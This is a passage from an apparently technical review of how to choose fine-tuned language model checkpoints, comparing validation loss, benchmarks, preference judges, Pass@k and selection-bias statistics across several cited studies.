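O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten directly tested whether developers can select models by loss. Their data came from four customer tasks, in security, leasing, support and documentation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples for one epoch, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. In some runs they updated all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They compared each model's loss with its judged quality on the same 200 test examples. GPT-5.5 judged quality using criteria developed with the customers.

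This gave 220 usable runs in four groups, one for each combination of model and tuning method. To combine the four tasks, the team standardized losses and quality scores within each task. The Spearman correlation between loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, so runs with lower loss tended to give better answers in every group. The team concluded that choosing by loss is sound as long as the model, dataset and tuning method stay the same.

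It does not extend this conclusion to comparisons between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but received lower scores from the judge.

The study's LoRA learning rates spanned a hundredfold range and included values high enough to make training unstable, which made a strong correlation more likely. A badly chosen learning rate harms both loss and quality, so a few such runs can produce much of a correlation. In two of the sixteen combinations of group and task, the eight runs had similar losses, and the correlation was close to zero (+0.13). Loss may therefore be useful for rejecting poor settings but much less useful for choosing between decent ones.

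The training data also made validation loss and judged quality more likely to agree. A language model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised its draft until it passed. The evaluator used the same criteria that the judge later applied, so every reference answer was good by the judge's standard, and a model that came closer to the references should have scored better. O'Neill and colleagues name this as their main caveat. Ordinary instruction data contain mediocre reference answers, which a model can learn to reproduce without getting better.

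The same study found a different result for epochs. The team trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. In every combination of model, tuning method and task, the loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through the eighth, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Judged quality did not get worse: it held or rose through eight epochs according to the detailed results, but did not improve after about two according to the paper's summary. Both descriptions would fit a change too small for the judge to measure reliably.

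Longer training often made the models worse at following instructions, which the task judge didn't measure. The team also tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop. With all its weights trained on the support task, it scored 73% after two epochs and 34% after eight, compared with 78% before tuning. In a follow-up with 10,000 and 15,000 examples, scores fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by 15 points on average.

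Choosing by loss would therefore have worked well for these customers. Two epochs gave about the same task quality as eight and kept more of the model's general ability to follow instructions. The loss didn't measure that general ability, because it was computed on the task's own examples, but its minimum happened to come before most of the damage to that ability.

### Explanations for the conflict

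The difference between chat and narrow tasks does not fully explain these results. The search agents and the tutor had well-defined goals, and their best checkpoints still came after the loss minimum. In the customer tasks, the loss also rose for several epochs without a matching fall in quality. The gap is largest in the chat run, but win rate and accuracy are measured in different units, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared directly.

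The number of acceptable answers is a more promising explanation. The more good wordings there are, the less the probability of any one of them reflects quality. Chang and colleagues' short-answer tasks show small differences, as this explanation would predict. The search agents show that the number of correct final answers is the wrong thing to count, because the loss covers every step on the way to the answer. A proper test would keep the checkpoints fixed and vary the number of reference answers, which none of these studies did.

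Data size probably affects how much quality a developer gives up by choosing checkpoints by validation loss. Between the first epoch and the last, the search agents gained an average of 6.1 points with one demonstration per question, and between 2.7 and 3.7 points with two, three or four. Data size had less effect on when the loss reached its minimum. In O'Neill and colleagues' follow-up with 15,000 examples, the loss was lowest at two epochs in five of six cases, so tripling the data did not make longer training look better by validation loss. All these datasets are small by the standards of commercial instruction tuning, and the results may not apply to a developer who trains on a million examples for a single epoch.

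The best-supported explanation is that differences in validation loss mean something different when comparing settings than when comparing epochs. O'Neill and colleagues used the same tasks and the same kind of judge for both comparisons, so neither subject matter nor data construction can explain why loss tracked quality across settings but not across epochs. After one epoch, models trained with different settings differ mainly in how well they have learned the task, and those that have learned less have both higher loss and worse answers. After several epochs, all the models have learned most of what the data can teach, and they differ more in how much probability they assign to particular wordings. This account fits the results for InstructGPT's models, which overfit on validation loss after one epoch but kept improving in human ratings.

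The learning-rate schedule is one possible reason why the chat model gained so much after its loss minimum while the customer models gained little or nothing. Kaur and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run, whereas O'Neill and colleagues gave every run a complete schedule, including the runs of one and two epochs.

The search agents allow a partial check, because the researchers trained them on schedules of three, five and seven epochs. After three epochs, the runs that had completed their schedule averaged 51.4% accuracy and the seven-epoch runs, partway through theirs, averaged 51.7%, so a complete schedule gave no advantage in these runs. A single run by O'Neill and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a model for eight epochs at a constant learning rate, and it reached about the same loss as the model with a falling rate but had a lower task score and did much worse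 on IFEval. With so little evidence, a developer who wants to know the right number of epochs should train a complete run for each candidate length, as well as comparing checkpoints within the longest run.

These results justify using loss to discard failed or badly configured runs, and judging generated answers to decide how long to train. The answers should cover more than the task itself. A judge that graded only support replies would have rated the eight-epoch model at least as high as the two-epoch one, even though the eight-epoch model's IFEval score had fallen by more than half.

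## Benchmark scores compared with human preference

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of validation loss because it scores the checkpoint's answers instead of the probability of one particular wording. It can still rank checkpoints differently from the people who use them, for four main reasons:

- It tests tasks that users rarely bring.
- Its questions or answer format were in the training data.
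- The developers tuned the model on it repeatedly.
- Scores are so high that chance and faulty questions decide the order.

The checkpoint that gives the best answers is not always the best starting point for further training.

### Tasks that users rarely bring

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models they had fine-tuned on the public task collections FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 points each). Public collections tend to contain tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also suspected that the public datasets contained too narrow a range of inputs.

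InstructGPT had gone through reinforcement learning and the other two models had not, so these percentages reflect more than the choice of tasks. The team's largest SFT model is a fairer comparison. The FLAN model beat it 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, although each was trained on about a million examples and the SFT model on only about 13,000 prompts. Even this comparison favours the SFT model, because its training prompts came largely from the same source as the test prompts.

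Benchmarks and preference conflicted more directly during reinforcement learning than in these results on training data. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion benchmark (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Labelers still clearly preferred the resulting models to the original GPT-3, so a developer choosing by those four benchmarks would have kept the model labelers liked less.

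The team then mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which greatly reduced the drops in benchmark scores but hardly changed the labelers' preferences. The labelers' ratings therefore didn't reflect a real difference in ability, probably because few of their prompts required that ability. A preference model trained on such ratings may miss the same difference.

Kaur and colleagues provide a second example, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead of people. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several instruction datasets and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on the usual benchmarks. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school mathematics problems. Instruct-SkillMix-D is the dataset used in the 15-epoch run described earlier, and Instruct-SkillMix is a later version.

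| Training data for Mistral-7B | Win rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | 58.6% | 38.0% |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest answers | 10.1% | 58.7% | 35.2% |
| Instruct-SkillMix-D, 4,000 examples | 29.8% | 58.4% | 36.5% |
| Instruct-SkillMix, 1,000 examples | 38.3% | 59.2% | 35.1% |
| Instruct-SkillMix, 4,000 examples | 36.7% | 58.5% | 31.8% |
| Mistral's own instruction tuning | 17.1% | 58.7% | 43.7% |

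The win rate varies by 28 points and MMLU by less than one. Chance alone could produce much of the variation in MMLU, since a score of 59% has a standard error of 0.4 points. Across nine of the team's own training sets, the Spearman correlation with win rate is 0.21 for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. (This leaves out two further sets with identical benchmark scores, one of which is probably a copying error.)

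MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, and training on a few thousand examples of good answers adds little to that knowledge. Its scores are therefore almost no help in judging which of these models answers instructions better, and a developer who picked the highest-scoring one would be choosing nearly at random.

One remedy is to build the test from real requests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes an evaluation that measures pretrained models' perplexity on conversations from UltraChat and WildChat, counting only the tokens that are hard to learn. The subject matter is closer to what users ask, but the score still depends on the wording of one reference answer.

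### Test items and formats in the training data

Benchmark questions can enter a model's training through preference data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on the Tülu 2 models, reports an example. The project measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The team then found that UltraFeedback, the preference data for its DPO stage, included TruthfulQA prompts. A higher score after DPO could therefore come from training on those prompts. A preference model trained on UltraFeedback would not provide an independent check, because its training data would include the same prompts.

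When checkpoints come from the same run, the effect of leaked questions depends on whether they were in the pretraining or the fine-tuning data. If they were in the pretraining data, every checkpoint has seen them, and much of the inflation cancels in a comparison. If they were in the fine-tuning data, later checkpoints have seen them more often. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked. An early checkpoint answers 60 of these correctly and a late one 90, while both do equally well on the rest. The late checkpoint then scores three percentage points higher without being any better on new questions. That gap is several times the average difference between selection rules in Chang and colleagues' mathematics runs.

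A developer who finds benchmark questions in the training data can remove them from the benchmark and score the checkpoints again. Paraphrases are harder to find, so a safer test uses questions written after the training data was collected. Comparing scores on the old and new questions is informative only if both sets are equally difficult, because harder questions could also lower the scores.

Familiarity with the format can have a similar effect even if no question has leaked. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the next generation of Tülu models, which went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The data for that last stage targeted GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems) and IFEval, which were also among the project's benchmarks. The team checked its training data for overlap with the test questions, and it is legitimate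 to practise a skill before testing it. But part of any gain may come from learning the answer format a benchmark requires. To test for this with IFEval, the team built IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"). A model that has learned only IFEval's kinds of constraint should do worse on it.

The opposite can happen when chat training moves a model away from the expected answer format. In the table above, training on 4,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples lowered Mistral's exact-match score on GSM8K by six points, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. The same data raised Gemma-2-9B's score by four points and Llama-2-13B's by eight. Either Mistral became worse at arithmetic or it began to state its answers in a form that the scoring rule missed. Reading a few dozen of the answers marked wrong would show which of these happened.

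### Repeated tuning on the same benchmarks

Before developers choose a checkpoint, they use benchmarks to make many other decisions, such as which data to mix, which algorithm to use and how to set the learning rate. If they keep whatever raises the score each time, some of the gains will be due to luck on a finite set of questions. Others will be real but narrow, such as better performance only on the kind of word problem in the benchmark.

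The Tülu 3 team guarded against both by splitting its benchmarks into a development set and an unseen set, and not looking at the unseen scores while building the models.

| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
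| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

A lower score on the unseen benchmarks does not by itself show overfitting, because those benchmarks may be harder. MMLU-Pro, for instance, was designed to be harder than MMLU. A better test is whether each decision that raised the development scores also raised the unseen ones. If a new data mixture adds three points on MATH and nothing on DeepMind Mathematics, the gain was probably specific to MATH. A developer can test checkpoint selection the same way, by choosing a checkpoint on the development benchmarks and then checking whether it also beats the last checkpoint on the unseen ones.

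Held-out benchmarks give less protection as a team learns what they contain. *Olmo 3* uses a suite of 43 tasks for development decisions on pretrained models and holds out four benchmarks, including BigBenchHard. The same institute had used BigBenchHard for development in Tülu 3, so what its researchers learned there may have influenced their later choices. Holding out benchmarks also does nothing about the first cause, since two sets of exam questions can agree with each other while both differ from what users ask.

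### Scores near the ceiling and faulty items

The Tülu 3 results also show what happens when a benchmark becomes too easy. Lambert and colleagues reported how the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored after each stage of training.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| HumanEval | 95.7% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
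| MATH | 63.4% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the DPO model answered only about eight more correctly than the SFT model. A score near 94% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is as large as the difference. From SFT to DPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 19 points and the score on MATH fell by 3.5 points, but neither change is visible in the GSM8K scores. Whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling depends on the models being compared. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that scores below 40% on GSM8K still has plenty of room to improve.

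Faulty questions lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 96%. A model can score higher only by giving the expected wrong answers, most easily by having memorized them. A higher score near the top can therefore be evidence of contamination instead of ability. Tests for code can also reject correct programs by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned.

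Faulty benchmark questions matter less when scores are low, because they lower every checkpoint's score by a similar amount. When two checkpoints both score above 90%, developers can find out what separates them by reading the questions that the two answer differently, which are usually few enough to read in an afternoon.

### Checkpoints meant for reinforcement learning

So far the chosen checkpoint has been the finished model, but many SFT checkpoints go on to reinforcement learning. At some companies a different team handles that stage, and the SFT team usually hands over the model with the best benchmark score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this is the right choice.

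The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, varying the amount of SFT data, the number of epochs and the selection of examples. They then trained these models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, measuring accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after this step. The project took more than a million GPU hours.

The best SFT model was often not the best after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving through four epochs of SFT, but its final accuracy, measured after reinforcement learning, stopped rising after two. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT accuracy quickly but led to a worse final result than training on a random selection. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. In one set of Llama models, SFT accuracy accounted for 43% of the variation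 in final accuracy.

The reason lies in how this kind of training works. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that did better than the group's average more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. A checkpoint's potential therefore depends on whether it can solve a problem at least occasionally. Pass@k measures this as the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

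$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all problems. With 4 correct answers out of 256, Pass@1 is 1.6%, but Pass@64 is 69%.

Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while checkpoint B solves every problem on 40% of its attempts. A has a higher Pass@1 than B (50% against 40%), but a much lower Pass@64 (50% against almost 100%). Reinforcement learning can make B more reliable on every problem, but it has no signal to learn from with A, because A's attempts at any given problem either all succeed or all fail.

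Kang and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy, Pass@64, and loss on held-out SFT examples as predictors of the final ranking. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| What varied between the SFT models | SFT accuracy | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: amount of data and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral: amount of data and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama: choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
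| Mistral: choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Validation loss has no value in the last two rows because models trained on different selections of examples also have different validation sets.

It is surprising that validation loss worked well here, because it was a poor guide to the quality of answers in most of the runs discussed earlier. Kang and colleagues also found that accuracy kept improving with more epochs while the loss rose, but models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. One plausible explanation is that a model that is very confident in memorized solutions writes much the same answer every time, which leaves few different answers for reinforcement learning to choose from. This would also help explain why OpenAI chose InstructGPT's finished SFT models by preference score but chose its starting models for reinforcement learning partly by loss.

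Kang and colleagues suggest discarding models that have both lower accuracy and higher loss than another candidate, then ranking the rest by Pass@64, rather than simply taking the checkpoint with the lowest loss. This requires generating at least 64 answers to every problem, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long.

The correlations come from two model families, because the Qwen models scored too similarly to rank. All the tasks were mathematical, and the candidates were mostly separate training runs rather than checkpoints from one run. The team reported each model's best result over several reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, which probably makes the final scores somewhat too high. Ordinary accuracy still predicted results fairly well, with correlations of about 0.7 or more. It is most likely to be misleading when some candidates were trained for many more epochs or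 on much easier examples than others.

### Checkpoints meant for preference alignment

DPO uses the SFT checkpoint in two roles. Training starts from its weights, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model, against which DPO measures every change. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

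where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\beta$ sets how strongly the changes count. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero for every pair, even if the checkpoint considers the rejected answer far more probable.

Suppose the checkpoint gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training moves them to −55 and −42. The bracket is now 7, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, but the model still assigns the rejected answer a much higher probability. If the checkpoint had started with the two answers about equally probable, the same changes would have put them in the right order.

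Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, argue that the usual choice, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, is often a poor starting point for preference alignment. SFT teaches a model to imitate reference answers, while preference alignment needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones. Their measure, RewardRank, estimates how well each checkpoint fits the preference objective before alignment. It requires no additional training, so a developer can rank all the checkpoints and run DPO only on the best.

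With the recipe for Zephyr, an open chat model trained with SFT and then DPO, the checkpoint chosen by RewardRank raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% over the baselines. This increase is relative, so a win rate of 15%, for example, would rise to about 25% at most. Even a fraction of that increase would exceed most of the gains from checkpoint selection described so far, perhaps because the choice affects a whole further stage of training.

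An earlier experiment supports the idea that the reference model matters separately from the starting weights. *sDPO* (2024) describes training two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, using three references: the SFT model, a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO. The last gave the best results, so agreement with preferences mattered more than general ability.

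Developers who align a model in several stages face this choice repeatedly. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, each selected checkpoint becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next stage. The paper's selection rule rewards the change since the previous stage, so the pair in the example above would count as a success even though the model still has it in the wrong order. The rule uses improvement in the order itself only to break ties.

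### Where a benchmark is the better guide

Despite these problems with benchmarks, a preference model is not always the better choice. In mathematics and code, a program can check whether an answer is right, while a preference model trained on people's general preferences may reward a confident style instead. In Tülu 3, for example, the 405-billion-parameter model gained 19 points in win rate between SFT and DPO but became worse at competition mathematics. A developer choosing between those two checkpoints for a mathematics tutor would have done better to ignore the win rate.

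A high win rate may also reflect similarity to the judge. Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples. Its win rate was 10.1% when an early version of GPT-4 wrote the training answers, and 19.6% when they came from GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge. The newer answers may well have been better, but the judge may also have preferred its own style, and the win rate doesn't separate the two effects. Benchmarks that check answers for correctness avoid this problem.

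For tasks that a program can check, the best selection measure is success on new problems like those users will bring, under the same conditions. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* chose its search agents this way. The weight such a test deserves depends on the share of users' requests that a program can check. That share is more than half for a mathematics tutor, but it was probably no more than a fifth for OpenAI's customers in 2022. For the remaining requests, the developers needed some judgment of quality, from people or from a model trained on their preferences.

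## How much selection on a limited set of prompts can gain

The selection bias that inflates a winning checkpoint's score is also called the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies it to public leaderboards of language models. Among models with the same true performance, those near the top tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones. Checkpoints from one training run are usually more alike than the models on a leaderboard, so luck can affect their ranking more.

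### The winner's overstated score

Suppose *K* checkpoints are equally good, and each one's average score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The checkpoint with the largest error scores highest, so the selection bias is the expected value of the largest of *K* errors. This equals $\kappa_K s$, where $\kappa_K$ depends only on *K* and is about 1.5 for ten checkpoints.

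A simple upper limit shows how slowly the bias grows with *K*. Let $M$ be the largest of the errors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_K$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda M}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_k}\big] = K e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because $e^{\lambda M}$ is one of the positive terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

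$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$. This limit holds even if the errors are correlated.

| Checkpoints (*K*) | Expected excess of the winner | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 1.18*s* |
| 4 | 1.03*s* | 1.67*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 2.15*s* |
| 31 | 2.06*s* | 2.62*s* |
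| 100 | 2.51*s* | 3.03*s* |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the upper limit, which some writers use as an estimate, is accurate only for large *K*. For four candidates it is about 60% too high.

The apparent gain from selection depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of checkpoints. A win rate near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of five percentage points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints will appear, on average, 7.7 points better than it is. With 400 prompts, this bias falls to 3.8 points. Increasing the number of checkpoints from 10 to 100 raises the bias by less than two thirds.

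Statisticians knew long before instruction tuning that choosing among models on a finite sample can overfit that sample. Chang and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Cawley and Talbot on this point, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*.

### The true gain from selection

Checkpoints usually do differ in quality, so selection can gain something real as well. Let *t* be the standard deviation of true quality among the checkpoints, and *r* the correlation between their true quality and their scores on the selection set. If both are normally distributed, a checkpoint whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected true quality *r* × *t* above average. The winner's score is on average $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the mean, so

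$$\text{expected true gain over an average checkpoint} = r\,t\,\kappa_K$$

With *r* = 0.6, *t* = 2 percentage points and ten checkpoints, selection gains about 1.8 points. It would gain 3.1 points with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts.

If the only error comes from the limited number of prompts, the variance of the scores is $t^2 + s^2$ and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

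The table applies this to ten checkpoints with *t* = 2 points and win rates near 50%.

| Prompts | Error (*s*) | Correlation (*r*) | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.37 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 350 | 2.7 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,400 | 1.3 | 0.83 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

As the number of selection prompts grows, the chosen checkpoint's measured lead shrinks and its true lead increases. A large measured lead on a small set of prompts is therefore mostly due to noise.

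Under these assumptions, the true lead is the measured lead multiplied by $r^2$. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. A developer can estimate $r^2$ by subtracting the expected error variance from the score variance, then dividing by the score variance. This gives a corrected estimate of the winner's lead without a separate test set, but the estimate is imprecise with only a few checkpoints.

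Hu and Tang tested a model of this kind on a different selection problem, in which small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the Qwen model generated four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection questions. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the average gain on the selection questions exceeded the gain on 600 held-out questions by 9.1 points with 16 selection questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Hu and Tang's model, which also accounted for the fact that only apparent improvements were accepted, had predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. Its predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

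After 11 to 20 rounds with the same questions, the surviving instruction's score was inflated by about 14 points with 16 questions and 2 points with 256. Developers who reuse a selection set across training runs risk similar inflation, because each comparison is another chance to pick a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

The formula for the true gain also treats the checkpoints as independent draws from a normal distribution. But checkpoints in a training run come in order, and their quality typically rises quickly and then levels off. A few poor early checkpoints make *t* large without improving the best checkpoint. The judge's errors can also lower *r*, and adding prompts does not remove systematic errors.

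### Fifteen epochs of one chat run

The chat model that Kaur and colleagues trained for 15 epochs shows how much these assumptions matter. By epoch 7, it had stopped improving noticeably on AlpacaEval, and the judge picked epoch 11. The later epochs can therefore show whether the judge could choose among good checkpoints as well as avoid poor ones.

| Epoch | Win rate, 100 selection prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) |
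|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 8 | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| 9 | 45.6% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
| 11 (chosen) | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 42.8% | 28.1% |
| 13 | 45.6% | 29.4% |
| 14 | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| 15 (last) | 44.1% | 30.8% |
| Average | 44.3% | 29.7% |

Epoch 11 scored 8.5 points above the average of these nine epochs on the selection prompts, but only 0.1 points above it on AlpacaEval. Using the judge to choose among the late checkpoints therefore produced no measurable gain on AlpacaEval.

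Noise can explain most of this. The nine win rates on the selection prompts have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, less than the roughly five points expected from chance with 100 independent win-or-lose verdicts per checkpoint. Subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores leaves none to attribute to real differences between checkpoints, so the best estimate of epoch 11's true lead is zero. If all nine checkpoints were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the highest score would on average be about six points above the mean.

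Neighbouring epochs provide further evidence. Between epochs 7 and 15, the win rate on the selection prompts changed by an average of 6.0 points from one epoch to the next, compared with 0.9 points on AlpacaEval. During epoch 14, the learning rate was between about 4% and 1% of its peak, so the weights can hardly have changed. Yet the win rate fell by seven points on the selection prompts and rose by one point on AlpacaEval.

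The correlation between the two win rates is 0.88 across all 15 epochs but only 0.11 across the last nine. A high correlation over a whole run is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose between neighbouring checkpoints, because early improvement can account for nearly all of the correlation.

The formula for the true gain overestimates it when applied to the whole run. With a correlation of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 5.0 points on AlpacaEval, it predicts that the best-scoring of the 15 checkpoints will be 7.6 points above their average. Even the best checkpoint on AlpacaEval was only 3.9 points above that average. Most of the variation came from the poor checkpoints at the start. Selection can avoid these, but their low scores don't make the best checkpoints any better.

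These figures come from one run, and AlpacaEval is somewhat noisy. AlpacaEval also shares any bias of the judge used to select checkpoints.

### Paired comparison on the same prompts

Having every checkpoint answer the same prompts does more than keep the scores on a common scale. It also reduces the noise, because a prompt that is hard for every checkpoint lowers all their scores alike. If the scores of checkpoints A and B vary across prompts with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference between their averages over *n* prompts is

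$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

The last term would be zero if each checkpoint were scored on a separate set of prompts. Suppose both standard deviations are 2, the correlation is 0.8 and each checkpoint is scored on 200 prompts. The standard error of the difference is 0.09 if the checkpoints share the same prompts and 0.20 if they don't. With separate sets, each checkpoint would need five times as many prompts to reach 0.09.

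For answers that are simply right or wrong, only the questions on which the checkpoints disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40. A leads by two percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{(60+40) - (60-40)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

If each checkpoint answered separate questions, with an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the same lead would be weak evidence that one checkpoint is better. Even a paired comparison needs many questions to detect a small difference. If the checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, it takes about 4,000 questions for a one-point lead to reach two standard errors.

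The error *s* in the earlier formulas should therefore include only the noise that differs between checkpoints. An unusually easy selection set raises every score but doesn't change which checkpoint is chosen. The *PragReST* project used the same selection questions for every checkpoint in every run of a given model, which allows paired comparisons both within and between runs.

Pairing can also save money on judging. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, observe that if two checkpoints give the same answer to a prompt, its score cancels from the comparison and the answer doesn't need to be judged. Long answers sampled separately are rarely identical, so the researchers used a sampling method that produces more matches. It draws an answer from the original model, and each checkpoint either keeps that answer or draws a replacement. The chance of keeping the answer depends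 on the probability the checkpoint assigns to it, and the replacements are chosen so that each checkpoint's answers still follow its own probabilities.

In their reinforcement-learning runs, this made 60 to 80% of the scores unnecessary for comparing the original model with the checkpoint from step 10, but only 6 to 7% for the checkpoint from step 250. The method thus avoids the most scoring when the models are most alike, which is also when their differences are hardest to measure. Together with the savings on scores, it reduced the random error in the measured gains by 23 to 28% compared with independent sampling, while using slightly less compute in total. That error comes only from sampling answers and does not include uncertainty about whether the chosen prompts represent users' requests.

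### Selection tested on separate questions

Chang and colleagues tested most directly what selection gains. They kept the training runs, checkpoints and test questions fixed and varied only the number of examples used for selection. Their main analysis covers 60 runs on mathematics, from 19 combinations of model, dataset and tuning method. They compared two ways of selecting a checkpoint, exact-match accuracy and agreement between checkpoints, against validation loss on the same examples. They then measured each chosen checkpoint on separate test questions.

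They repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on commonsense questions. For these, they fixed the procedure before training and made all their choices before looking at the test results. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The full selection sets had 305 to 313 examples for mathematics and 1,024 for commonsense.

| Task and selection rule | Full selection set instead of 32 examples | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with last checkpoint |
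|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

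More examples improved both rules, and both beat selection by loss. Neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, because all four intervals in the final column include zero. Selection could still help, but the intervals limit the likely gain. In the mathematics runs, an average gain much above a third of a point would be hard to reconcile with the data.

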